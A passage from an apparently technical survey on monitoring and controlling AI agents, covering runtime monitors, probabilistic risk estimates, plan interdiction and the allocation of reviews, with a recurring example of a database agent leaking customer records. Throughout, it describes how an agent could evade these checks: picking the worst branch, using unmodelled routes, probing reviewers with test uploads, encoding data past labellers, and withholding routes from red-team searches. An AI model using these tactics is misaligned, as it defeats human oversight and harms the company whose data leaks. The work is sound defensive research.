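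Monitoring may also require rules that involve counting. The rule "No more than 1% of the customer table may leave in any 24 hours" would catch a slow leak through the logs, but basic temporal logic lacks the arithmetic to express it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, recommends richer languages for rules about rates.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules while an agent works. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record so far and uses a solver, a program that checks logical conditions, to determine whether the longer record would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate another call, until one passes or the retries run out. One rule for a shop's service agent allows it to open an order only if it has already identified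 the customer and the order belongs to that customer.

On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and GPT-5 from 83.7% to 100%. Both models also completed slightly more tasks while following the rules. Here, 100% means that the agents obeyed the rules as the researchers had written them. A shop with a fixed list of tools and a written policy is a favourable case, while an agent with a general command line has many more ways to send a file.

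*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports weaker results from replaying recorded runs against five general rules. Each rule requires approval before a risky kind of action, such as a payment, a deletion or an export. The rules flagged 71.8% of the attack chains in STAC, a collection of attacks built from harmless-looking tool calls. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders hide instructions in what an agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. They flagged about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks before the final harmful call.

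The false alarms are partly due to the benchmark. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so the user cannot approve anything the agent later proposes, and the rules flag every risky action. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Kamath and colleagues used, the user confirmed a proposal before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of runs. The same rules might raise far fewer false alarms there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure detection.

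When the rule for bank transfers was narrowed to flag only payments to recipients missing from earlier account data, false alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, though there were only 25 such runs. Detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The researchers then planted a line formatted like a directory entry that listed the attacker as a known recipient, and 94% of the flagged runs passed the check. They reduced that figure to zero by trusting only answers to lookups that the agent itself had made. This repair is aimed at outside attackers, and an agent that was itself trying to cause the leak might be able to add the recipient to the directory and then look it up.

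Another approach is to check the plan before the agent starts. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, a system that turns an agent's proposed plan into a set of states and transitions and tests it against temporal rules. This covers steps that a monitor watching the run cannot yet observe, but any changes the agent makes to its plan after it starts need a separate check.

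### Estimating the risk of a run

An automaton blocks the upload when the agent attempts it. A probabilistic monitor is designed to warn earlier, by estimating how often runs that reached the same point ended badly. The main example is *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard.

ProbGuard reduces each situation to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions chosen by an expert. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is an abstract state. ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the agent's current state and raises an alarm if the chance of staying safe is below a threshold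 θ.

For the database agent, suppose past runs gave these frequencies:

| From | To | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Records read | Records outside the database | 0.10 |
| Records read | Analysis | 0.90 |
| Analysis | Records outside the database | 0.05 |
| Analysis | Safe end | 0.95 |
| Records outside the database | Leak | 0.50 |
| Records outside the database | Safe end | 0.50 |

The risk r in each state is the average of the risks in the states that may follow, weighted by their chances. A leak has risk 1 and a safe end has risk 0, so the calculation runs backwards from the end:

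r(outside) = 0.5

r(analysis) = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

r(records read) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.0725

The risk is 7.25% when the agent has read the records, falls to 2.5% if it moves on to analysis, and rises to 50% once the records are outside the database. With θ at 0.9, the monitor raises an alarm when the risk exceeds 10%, so it raises none until the records are outside. With θ at 0.95, it raises an alarm on every repair that involves reading records. Under the costs in the previous section, halting the agent is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%, and asking the user is worthwhile when it is above 0.5%. The company should therefore ask the user at the start and halt the agent if the records leave the database.

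The accuracy of these calculations depends on the estimated frequencies, and Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs. If the true chance of moving from "analysis" to "outside" is 5%, there is a 21% chance that the move never occurs in 30 visits to "analysis". ProbGuard can add one imaginary observation to every transition that an expert considers possible, so that none gets an estimated chance of zero. With little data, though, these additions have a large effect. If two past runs reached "outside" and neither leaked, they raise the estimated chance of a leak from zero to 1 in 4. Wang and Wei calculate that a statistical guarantee on the household chains would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

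ProbGuard was tested on household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response to an alarm | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
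| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping runs at random would cut unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion. With θ at 0.9, stopping the agent cut unsafe runs by 94% and completed tasks by 82%, which is only slightly better than random. Warnings did far better, cutting unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by 20%. But this agent had no reason to want a fire, and a warning would be less useful against an agent that intends the harm.

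In driving tests, ProbGuard monitored Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written control rules and contains no language model. With θ at 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest warning was useless because each check takes about a tenth of a second. With θ at 0.7, the longest warning grew to 38.66 seconds, but the extra time means little because ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

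### An agent that picks the worst branch

The 7.25% risk is an average over past runs, and an agent that wants the leak does not have to behave like the average. If it controls every step, it can move the records outside and send them, which makes the risk 100%. If the last step depends on something it cannot control, such as an unreliable connection, the risk is still 50%. A single run by such an agent among 10,000 past runs would hardly change the frequencies, and the monitor would assign it the same 7.25% risk as every other run.

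Wang and Wei acknowledge that a Markov chain does not account for anything about the past that the abstract state leaves out. The database chain assigns the same risk to an agent in the state "outside" whether it exported a backup on request or hid the records in an archive with a misleading name. Their statistical guarantee covers errors in the learned frequencies, but not errors caused by leaving a relevant fact out of the state.

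One reply is that much harm is accidental, and past behaviour is good evidence of what a robot that forgets the stove will do. A company can also keep the automaton as a second check, since its result doesn't depend on how often anything happened before. The chain could then trigger a question when the agent reads the records, while the automaton blocks an unapproved upload even if the run's estimated risk was low. Another option is to treat the branches as choices and calculate the risk for an agent that always takes the worst one, which requires a search for the agent's best plan.

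### Harms that depend on meaning

A rule about reads and transfers cannot detect whether a paragraph is misleading or whether a chart reveals somebody's illness. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* also tested its five general rules on R-Judge, a set of labelled agent records in which much of the harm lies in what the text means. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished between the two.

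*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, 2026) proposes having a language model label each event, for instance as "contains personal data", and then using a temporal formula to check the order of the labels. In the tests, small models used as labellers matched or beat frontier models that judged the whole record themselves. Language models judged order less well when the relevant events were further apart and when there were more rules. This supports using the formula to check order, especially on long runs.

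The guarantee then depends on how accurate the labels are. If the labeller recognises 95% of reads and 95% of transfers, and its mistakes are independent, it recognises both the read and the transfer in route 1 about 90% of the time. The figure could be much lower if the agent wants to leak the data, because it can try to word or encode the data so that the labeller misses it. For customer records, the company may do better to require approval for every outbound transfer once the agent has read them, whatever the transfer seems to contain. The approver would still have to notice a leak hidden in an ordinary-looking file.

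## Finding the most dangerous plan by search

A company can look for the plan that would hurt it most, block that plan, and look again. Researchers call this method plan interdiction. Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) contrast it with ordinary computer security, which in their view mostly stops attacks that somebody has already seen.

The method requires some idea of the agent's objective. We assume for now that a leak is worth 10 to the database agent and that the company knows this.

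### The company moves first

Letchford and Vorobeychik (2013), in *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans*, treat the problem as a Stackelberg game. The defender first commits to what it will block, and the attacker sees this and chooses the best plan that remains. They had human hackers in mind, but an AI agent can take the attacker's place.

The attacker's side is a standard planning problem. The world consists of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. A simplified version of the database looks like this:

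| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export the customer table | None | A file holds the records | 2 |
| Copy records to a log | None | A log holds the records | 2 |
| Build a package | None | A package holds the records | 3 |
| Upload | A file or log holds the records | The records are outside | 3 |
| Publish | A package holds the records | The records are outside | 4 |

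The blocking costs are invented, like the route costs, and represent the honest work that would stop.

Write V(p) for the value to the agent of the goals that plan p reaches, and C(p) for the cost of its actions. If the company chooses a set of blocks B, the agent's best response is

p*(B) = the plan with the largest V(p) − C(p) among those that B leaves open.

Doing nothing is also a plan and is worth 0. The company chooses B to minimise

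L(p*(B)) + K(B),

where L is the company's loss from the agent's plan and K is the cost of the blocks.

These aims are not exact opposites, because the cost of the blocks matters only to the company. The company may therefore do best by leaving some harm possible. In Vorobeychik and Pritchard's example, the defender lets the attacker reach a minor target because protecting it would cost more than the damage. Similarly, the company would do better to leave the database exposed if a leak cost only 5, since closing all three routes costs at least 6.

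The model also needs a rule for what the agent does when two plans are equally good for it. If a leak were worth exactly 6 to the agent, it would gain nothing overall by taking route 3, so it would have no preference between leaking and doing nothing. A cautious company assumes the agent will leak. Letchford and Vorobeychik tried both the cautious assumption and the hopeful one and found almost no difference in the defender's results on their test problems, but a tie can matter, as it does in this example.

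They also proved that deciding whether any set of blocks achieves a given result for the defender is PSPACE-complete, even if each measure blocks only one action. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in all cases, though many cases are easy. Finding a single plan is already this hard in general, so adding the company's choice of blocks does not move the problem into a harder class.

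### Three plans instead of 10³⁹

The company's problem could in principle be written with one constraint for each plan:

U ≥ V(p) − C(p) − Zδ(p).

Here U is what the agent ends up with, δ(p) is 1 if the blocks stop plan p and 0 otherwise, and Z is a very large number. If p is open, U must be at least what the agent would get from p. Subtracting Z removes this requirement when p is blocked.

Nobody can write out 10³⁹ constraints. Letchford and Vorobeychik therefore begin without any and add them as needed, which is known as constraint generation:

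1. Find the best blocks against the plans found so far.
2. Ask a planner for the agent's best plan, given those blocks.
3. If this plan pays the agent more than step 1 predicted, add it to the collection and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

For the database, the loop runs as follows:

| Round | Plans found so far | Best blocks against them | Planner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Route 1, worth 7 |
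| 2 | Route 1 | Export, for 2 | Route 2, worth 6 |
| 3 | Routes 1 and 2 | Upload, for 3 | Route 3, worth 4 |
| 4 | All three | Upload and package, for 6 | Nothing better than 0 |

In round 3 the company drops its block on exports, because blocking uploads costs 3 and closes both routes, whereas blocking exports and log copies would cost 4. The final blocks cost 6, less than the loss of 10. The planner generated three plans that nobody had to list beforehand.

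A company that kept every earlier block and added the cheapest new one each time would end up blocking exports, log copies and packages, at a total cost of 7. Letchford and Vorobeychik also tested a greedy method, which adds a block only if it immediately improves the defender's position. Here, that method would stop without blocking anything, because blocking exports alone would not improve the company's position when the agent can switch to route 2. On their own test problems, the greedy method came close to the best result, and on the larger problems it used about a tenth of the memory.

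The loop ends because each round either confirms the current blocks or adds a new plan, and the number of plans is finite. Letchford and Vorobeychik keep it finite by allowing the attacker a fixed number of steps and a finite list of actions. The loop can still end when plans may repeat actions without limit. Horčík, Torralba and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* that a plan's cost depends only on which actions it contains and how often, so only finitely many plans are worth considering.

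Free text makes the number of possible actions infinite, so the company has to group them, for instance by treating every upload of customer records as the same action whatever the file is called. If the planner always returns the best plan, the limited number of blocks also guarantees that the search ends. Once the planner has found the agent's best response to a set of blocks, the company never needs to run it on that set again. The database has five possible blocks and therefore only 32 sets.

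The number of rounds may be much smaller than the number of plans. *Best Response Intersection* describes a similar search for protecting power grids. If the defender can protect at most k targets and the attacker can hit at most z, the search needs the attacker's best response at most

(k + z)! / (k! z!)

times, however many targets there are. The same count applies to the database if the company insists on stopping every plan it finds. With at most two blocks and two-step plans, the planner can produce at most 6 plans. With five blocks and 30-step plans, the limit is about 325,000. That is still a lot of planning, but it doesn't grow when the agent gets more tools.

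### Larger problems and uncertain actions

Letchford and Vorobeychik tested the loop on 20 problems from a 2006 planning competition, ranging from 46 possible actions and one goal to 490 actions and 27 goals. A planner guaranteed to find the best plan was too slow on most of them. With SGPlan, a fast heuristic planner that can miss the best plan, the loop took between 10 and 100 seconds on all but one problem.

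Oddly, the loop was often much faster than an exact search for the attacker's best plan with nothing blocked. Letchford and Vorobeychik's explanation is that even the first blocks make the planner's problem much smaller. The result is encouraging for a company with a few hundred well-defined actions, but competition problems come with complete and correct rules, and a company would have to write its own.

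The basic model assumes that every action works, but it can also handle an action that sometimes fails if the agent can keep trying. An action that costs c per attempt and succeeds with probability q costs c/q on average, so the planner can use c/q as the action's cost. If building the package accounted for 5 of route 3's cost of 6 and worked only half the time, the route would cost 11, and a leak worth 10 would no longer justify it.

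Other uncertainty is harder, because the agent may need a different next step for each outcome. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which gives the chance of each next state for every state and action. It extends the Markov chain in ProbGuard by letting the agent choose an action in each state. The same loop works, but Letchford and Vorobeychik had to store every state separately. Their program ran out of memory on anything larger than a small example with 16 actions, including every competition problem. The number of states doubles with each true-or-false fact, so 30 facts give about a billion.

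Later methods avoid listing every state. According to Vorobeychik and Pritchard, Panda and Vorobeychik used factored models, which describe how each fact changes instead of how each complete state changes. This method could handle larger problems but still scaled poorly. A newer approach uses reinforcement learning, which learns from trial and error, to estimate how well an attacker can do from any starting state. The company can then treat blocking uploads as starting the agent in a state without an upload tool, and compare blocks without planning again each time. The comparison depends on the learned estimates, which may be inaccurate for starting states unlike those in the training data.

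### What each further block achieves

The company may not want to put a single figure on the loss from a leak. In *Stackelberg Planning*, Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2018) avoid this by reporting the whole trade-off between the defender's spending and the cost of the attacker's cheapest remaining plan. For the database, the trade-off has four points:

| Company spends | Blocks | Cheapest leak costs the agent |
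|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3 |
| 2 | Export | 4 |
| 3 | Upload | 6 |
| 6 | Upload and package | No route left |

For every other set of blocks, one of these costs less and makes the leak at least as hard. The calculation uses the agent's costs but not the value the agent places on a leak. If the company later learns that a leak is worth 5 to the agent, it can see from the table that spending 3 is enough to make every remaining route unprofitable.

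In Speicher and colleagues' model, the defender may also need several steps. In one test, the defender is a saboteur who has to travel to a road before closing it, and each closed road limits where the saboteur can go next. The search considers the defender's possible sequences and uses a planner to find the attacker's best plan after each one. To save time, it doesn't rerun the planner when a measure leaves the attacker's current best plan intact. For example, while route 1 is the agent's best plan, blocking packages doesn't affect it.

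Speicher and colleagues tested this on 3,263 problems, allowing 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. They solved 80% to 100% of the problems based on the puzzle game Sokoban, where the defender only has to place a few walls. On two sets of transport problems they solved very few, even with few defensive measures, because finding the attacker's best plan took too long.

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, apply the approach to placing detectors. An intruder is already somewhere in a network and moves towards a valuable target between the defender's visits. In the version closest to plan interdiction, the intruder knows where the detectors are. If the intruder takes λ steps per hour on average and the defender returns μ times per hour, the chance of completing at least n steps before the next visit is

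(λ / (λ + μ))ⁿ.

Kouam and Rass set λ at 2 and μ at 1, so a two-step route succeeds 44% of the time and a five-step route only 13%. But an AI agent might take 1,000 steps between reviews, in which case a five-step route would succeed 99.5% of the time and a 30-step route 97%. Making the agent take a longer route would then give the company almost no protection.

The largest network in the study, a deliberately insecure web application called Unguard, had 33 points and several independent routes to its targets. The intruder succeeded 9% of the time against five detectors placed by the search. It succeeded 27.5% of the time when the defender guarded the shortest routes instead, because it took a parallel route. In a smaller robot network, many routes passed through one point, and guarding the shortest route was the best choice for a defender with a single detector. The advantage of searching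 therefore depends on how many alternative routes the attacker has, and an agent with a general command line normally has many.

### Measures the agent cannot predict

Letchford and Vorobeychik assume that the agent knows exactly what the company has blocked. A company can sometimes do better by choosing at random what to block. Suppose it has one reviewer, who can watch either uploads or package publications during a job and catches any leak there. If the agent knows that the reviewer is watching uploads, it can leak the data by publishing a package and always succeed. If the reviewer chooses at random with equal chances, a leak by either route succeeds only half the time.

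Finding the right probabilities is a large problem when there are many possible checks and plans. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double-oracle method to solve it in 2003. In their example, a robot has to cross a building while an opponent's hidden sensors look for it. With 100 possible positions and two sensors, the opponent has 4,950 possible placements, and the robot has far more possible paths.

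The double-oracle method starts with a few options for each side and finds an equilibrium for this small game, which is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own. It then looks for each side's best response among all its options, adds those responses to the game, and repeats. For the reviewer, and for an agent that cares only about getting the records out, it runs like this:

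| Round | Reviewer's options | Agent's options | Leak succeeds in this small game | Range for the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch uploads | Route 1 | Never | 0% to 100% |
| 2 | Watch uploads | Routes 1 and 3 | Always | 0% to 100% |
| 3 | Watch uploads or publications | Routes 1 and 3 | Half the time | 50% |

The agent's best response gives the top of the range, because it is the most the agent could achieve against the reviewer's current strategy. The reviewer's best response gives the bottom. When the top and bottom are equal, the method has solved the full game. The method never added route 2 to the calculation, because route 2 needs an upload just as route 1 does.

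McMahan, Gordon and Blum report in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* that their algorithms were at least ten times faster on the robot problem than solving the whole game at once. Such a speedup is not guaranteed in general, and in some games the double-oracle method needs an exponential number of rounds.

Horčík and colleagues show that an ordinary planner can compute the best responses when the adversary's measures add costs to actions. In their example, a traveller can take one of three roads, which cost 1, 5 and 53. A robber waits on the first road 52% of the time and on the second 48%, and takes 100 from anyone he meets. The planner adds the average theft to each road's cost and gets 1 + 52, 5 + 48 and 53. All three roads now cost 53 on average, so the traveller cannot gain by switching. The planner needs no model of the robber's intentions, because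 the adjusted costs already account for his random choice.

Random checks work only if the agent can't find out in advance what will be checked. McMahan and colleagues state this assumption and warn that their method cannot produce plans that test whether a path is being watched. An agent could upload a harmless file containing what looks like a customer record and see whether the reviewer reacts. OpenAI's long-running model got similar feedback when a scanner blocked its credential. The company could make such tests less useful by making a new random choice before each transfer, or by delaying the reviewer's reaction until the end of the job. A delayed reaction would come too late to stop a real leak, however, unless the system also held the file back.

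### When the search finds no plan

The search can prove that a leak is impossible within the company's model, but the model may omit actions that the agent can take. Suppose the agent can also send error reports to an outside software supplier, and nobody included this action in the model. After the company blocks uploads and packages, the planner finds no plan that leaks the records. The agent then pastes them into an error report, and the company loses 10 from the leak on top of the 6 it paid for the blocks.

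A model that includes an action the agent can't take is less dangerous than one that omits an action it can take. The company may block something unnecessarily, but it doesn't gain false confidence. It is therefore safer to include doubtful actions and let the planner use them. The same applies to effects. If nobody is sure whether an error report can contain customer data, the model should include that possibility.

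Different searchers may not even find the same possible actions. Kouam and Rass used AI agents to map the possible attacks on Unguard, and they report that the maps varied with the agents' abilities. A company could combine several maps to reduce the gaps, but this would not show that none remained.

Searching an imperfect model can still expose mistakes in rules that people have written. For example, the automaton in the previous section did not treat "publish" as a transfer. A company can add the automaton's state to the planning model and have the planner search for a leak that the automaton allows. The planner will return route 3 without anyone having to think of it first, as long as the model correctly records that publishing sends a package outside the company.

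The planner must also be at least as good as the agent at finding plans. Suppose the company's planner misses route 3. The loop then stops in round 3 with only uploads blocked and predicts no leak. The agent takes route 3, and the company loses 13 in total, more than the 10 it would have lost with no blocks.

Speicher and colleagues measured how misleading a weaker planner can be by replacing their exact planner with a faster one that accepts any workable plan. The faster planner solved many more of the transport problems, but it made the attacker's task look harder than it was. The area under the trade-off curve, a rough measure of how much the defences seem to hinder the attacker, was about 10% too large on average and twice the correct size in one group of problems. The comparison needs the exact answer, so it covered only problems the exact planner had solved, and the error may be greater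 on harder ones.

To remedy this, Letchford and Vorobeychik use the fast planner in most rounds and check the final answer with an exact one. No exact planner exists for everything a language-model agent can do with a command line. For such an agent, finding a plan is useful evidence of a gap, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety.

Even when the search finds every route, the company may leave one open because it seems too costly for the agent to take. An agent that values a leak at 5 should avoid route 3, but it may misjudge the route's cost or publish the records by accident. Closing that route too would cost the company another 3.

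### Language models as the planner

When no exact planner is available, a language model could search for dangerous plans instead. The company would build a copy of its system, fill it with fake customer records, and ask the model to extract them despite the current blocks. Each success would supply a plan for the next round. The company would also have less need to describe every action by hand, because the model can try whatever the copy allows.

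Research on games gives some idea of how well this might work. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, inside a loop that generalises the double-oracle method. In each round the model receives the opponents' current strategies, as code or as a description, and writes a program intended to beat them. A 2025 system also used a model to write such programs, but it did not revise them based on their results.

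The tests used a small version of poker, in matches of 100 hands. Searching more for each response produced a better final strategy. With a single attempt per round, the strategy's worst average loss against three test opponents was 19.6. Letting the model revise a losing program up to ten times reduced this to 9.8, and a much larger evolutionary search reduced it to 4.4. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in the same kind of loop did far worse, at 58.4. An opponent designed to beat the final strategy might expose more weaknesses than these three did.

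Similarly, if the model looks only briefly for leaks, the company will block only the obvious ones. The model also needs to be told which actions the company has already blocked, because information about an opponent can reduce the worst loss. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, programs written without information about the opponents won on average but lost by 614 points over 1,000 rounds to the opponent they did worst against. With descriptions of the opponents, the worst loss was 67 points.

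Because the responses are programs, people can read them. One poker program estimated how often its opponent folded and used the estimate to decide when to bluff. A readable plan for a leak would help the company see which step to block and whether the same trick would work with other tools.

But games are a favourable case because the rules are fixed and the computer can score every attempt. Hennes and colleagues also acknowledge that the model had probably read about strategies for a game like rock-paper-scissors during training, and they leave open whether the method would work for games with much more to observe. A copy of a company's network is closer to that harder case, and it may differ from the real network in ways that matter, such as which outside services it can reach.

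If 300 independent attempts all fail, the company can conclude that the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%. But at a rate of 1%, 10,000 attempts by deployed agents would produce about 100 leaks. The estimate also applies only to agents that search the way the tested model does. A newer model, or the same model with more time, may succeed more often.

If the search used the same model as the deployed agent, the two would be equally capable. But if leaking were one of that model's objectives and it recognised the test, it would have a reason to withhold its best route. A different model might not have that objective, but it could be worse at finding plans. The company can run both models and add every route that either one finds, though a route that one model withholds and the other cannot find would remain open.

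## Choosing what to inspect when the agent's objective is unknown

The search for dangerous plans started from a known objective, in which a leak was worth 10 to the database agent. A company without this figure must still decide what to block and what to review, and the right method depends on exactly what it doesn't know.

The company may have a list of types and a probability for each. It may know only a range, such as that a leak is worth between 2 and 10 to the agent. It may know the payoffs but not how reliably the agent picks the plan with the highest payoff. Or the agent's real objective may be missing from the company's list. Researchers have methods for probabilities, ranges and unreliable choices, but much less to offer when the objective is missing.

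### Why behaviour does not settle the objective

One remedy is to watch the agent and work out its objective, which machine-learning researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. This method infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every way of behaving equally good. They suggested picking the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, but this is a rule of thumb, and the agent may have a different reward.

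A reward of zero is easy to dismiss, but other candidates are not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that favours better actions but chooses with some randomness. They assume that the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state, and what each action leads to. Even then, the observer can assign any value v(s) to each state s, and the reward

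f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

will produce exactly the observed behaviour. Here π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, λ measures the randomness of its choices, γ is the weight it gives to the next step compared with the present one, and T(s′|s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states.

Suppose the database agent, before it has a file of records, exports the table half the time and works on indexes the other half. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9. If v is 0 everywhere, the formula gives both actions the same reward. If v is 10 once the file exists and 0 before, the reward for exporting is 9 lower than the reward for index work, but the agent still exports half the time because of the value of having the file. The two agents behave identically until the company makes exports easier, and then the second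 one exports more often.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 argument that patterns of behaviour observed under one policy may not hold once the policy changes. A company planning new blocks has the same problem, because it needs to know how the agent will behave after the change but has only seen how the agent behaved before.

According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent. If an agent exports a table today to upload it next week, such a method would infer that the agent values exporting for its own sake.

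Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test, based on the rank of a matrix, for whether a set of environments is varied enough. The company could therefore run the agent in several copies of its system, each with different tools, and compare what it does. But the theory assumes that the agent pursues the same objective in every copy and reveals it through its choices, which may not be true if the agent can tell a copy from the real system.

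The company may not need the exact reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learned reward is good enough if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true one. By the same reasoning, if every objective that fits the agent's record warrants the same review, the company can proceed with that review.

### One reviewer and two types

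The right review often depends on the agent's objective. Suppose the company can review either exports or code deployments in each job, but not both, and a review always prevents the harm. One type of agent leaks records, causing a loss of 10, and another deploys unchecked code, causing a loss of 4. If the company reviews exports with probability p and deployments otherwise, its expected loss is 10(1 − p) against the leaker and 4p against the deployer.

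No value of p is best against both types. The Bayesian rule weights each type by its probability. This approach goes back to John Harsanyi, who in 1967 extended game theory to players with uncertain payoffs by assuming that everyone knows the probabilities. If q is the chance that a harmful agent is a leaker, the company minimises

10q(1 − p) + 4(1 − q)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its minimum is at one end unless the line is flat. The company should always review exports if q is above 4/14 (about 29%) and never if q is below that.

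The worst-case rule does not use q and minimises the larger of the two losses. This minimum occurs where the losses are equal, at 10(1 − p) = 4p, which gives p = 10/14, or about 71%.

| Rule | Exports reviewed | Loss to a leaker | Loss to a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with q = 0.30 | 100% | 0 | 4 |
| Bayesian, with q = 0.25 | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Worst case | 71% | 2.86 | 2.86 |

A change of five percentage points in q reverses the company's review policy. The company would need records of several hundred harmful agents to tell 25% from 30% with any confidence, and it presumably has few or none.

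If q really is 0.25, the Bayesian rule has an expected loss of 2.5, and the worst-case rule's is 0.36 higher. If the company believes q is 0.25 but it is actually 0.5, the Bayesian rule never reviews exports and has an expected loss of 5. The Bayesian schedule also lacks the protection of random checks, since it always reviews the same thing.

### Regret

The worst-case rule can waste reviews on harms that a review hardly reduces. The minimax-regret rule avoids this by comparing each loss with the best the company could have done if it had known the type. For type θ, the regret is

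R(p, θ) = L(p, θ) − the smallest loss possible against θ,

and the company minimises the larger of its two regrets. In the example, a company that knew the type could always review the right thing and lose nothing. The smallest possible loss is therefore 0 for both types, regret equals loss, and the rule again reviews exports 71% of the time.

Now suppose that a reviewed deployment still costs 2, because the reviewer finds the faulty code only after it has run for a while. The loss to a deployer becomes 2 + 2p. Under the worst-case rule, the company therefore reviews deployments more often than before. It reviews exports 67% of the time and loses 3.33 to either type. Under the regret rule, it reviews exports more often instead, because a company that knew it faced a deployer would still lose 2, so the regret is only 2p. It reviews exports 83% of the time and loses 1.67 to a leaker and 3.67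 to a deployer.

The regret rule seems better here because a review of exports saves 10, while a review of deployments now saves only 2. A company that could not survive a loss above some limit would have reason to prefer the worst-case rule.

*Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives a more extreme example with one guard and three targets. If the first target is attacked, the defender loses 7 when it is unguarded and 6 when it is guarded. The worst-case rule keeps the guard there all the time, although this reduces the loss by only 1. The defender could then lose 11 more than if it had known the attacker's payoffs. The regret rule splits the guard's time between the three targets (34%, 44% and 22%) and reduces this extra loss to 6.2.

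### Blocks against several types

Letchford and Vorobeychik also use the Bayesian rule to extend the search for dangerous plans. They average the company's loss over types and run the planner separately for each type.

Suppose 40% of database agents are honest, 40% value a leak at 5, and 20% value it at 10. The last two shares are far too high for real agents, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

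| Blocks | Cost of the blocks | Agents that still leak | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% | 6 |
| Upload | 3 | 20% | 5 |
| Upload and package | 6 | None | 6 |

The company's best option is to block uploads and accept that one agent in five will leak through a package. If only 1 agent in 10,000 wanted the leak, permanent blocks that caused a loss of 6 would be worthwhile only if a leak caused a loss of more than 60,000. For rare types of agent, a review that causes little loss and leaves the tools in place is therefore easier to justify than a block.

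Letchford and Vorobeychik tested this extension on four of their planning problems. They generated nine types that differed in what the attacker could do at the start, then merged them into fewer types. On three of the four problems, the running time grew more slowly than exponentially as they added types. The defender did almost as well with fewer than half the types, and on three problems even a single merged type gave a near-optimal result. The program needed too much memory to handle larger problems on a computer with 8 gigabytes.

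This is encouraging for a company that is unsure which tools its agent knows how to use. It is weaker evidence about unknown objectives, because the nine types differed in their abilities, not their objectives. In the review example, merging the leaker with the deployer would leave the company no basis for dividing its reviews. The method also selects fixed blocks, so it cannot produce a random schedule such as reviewing exports 71% of the time.

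### When only ranges are known

Security games are a simple kind of Stackelberg game in which a defender divides a few guards among several targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. In airport security, experts can often say that one target is more attractive than another without giving either a numerical value. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) therefore requires only the lowest and highest value that each target might have for the attacker.

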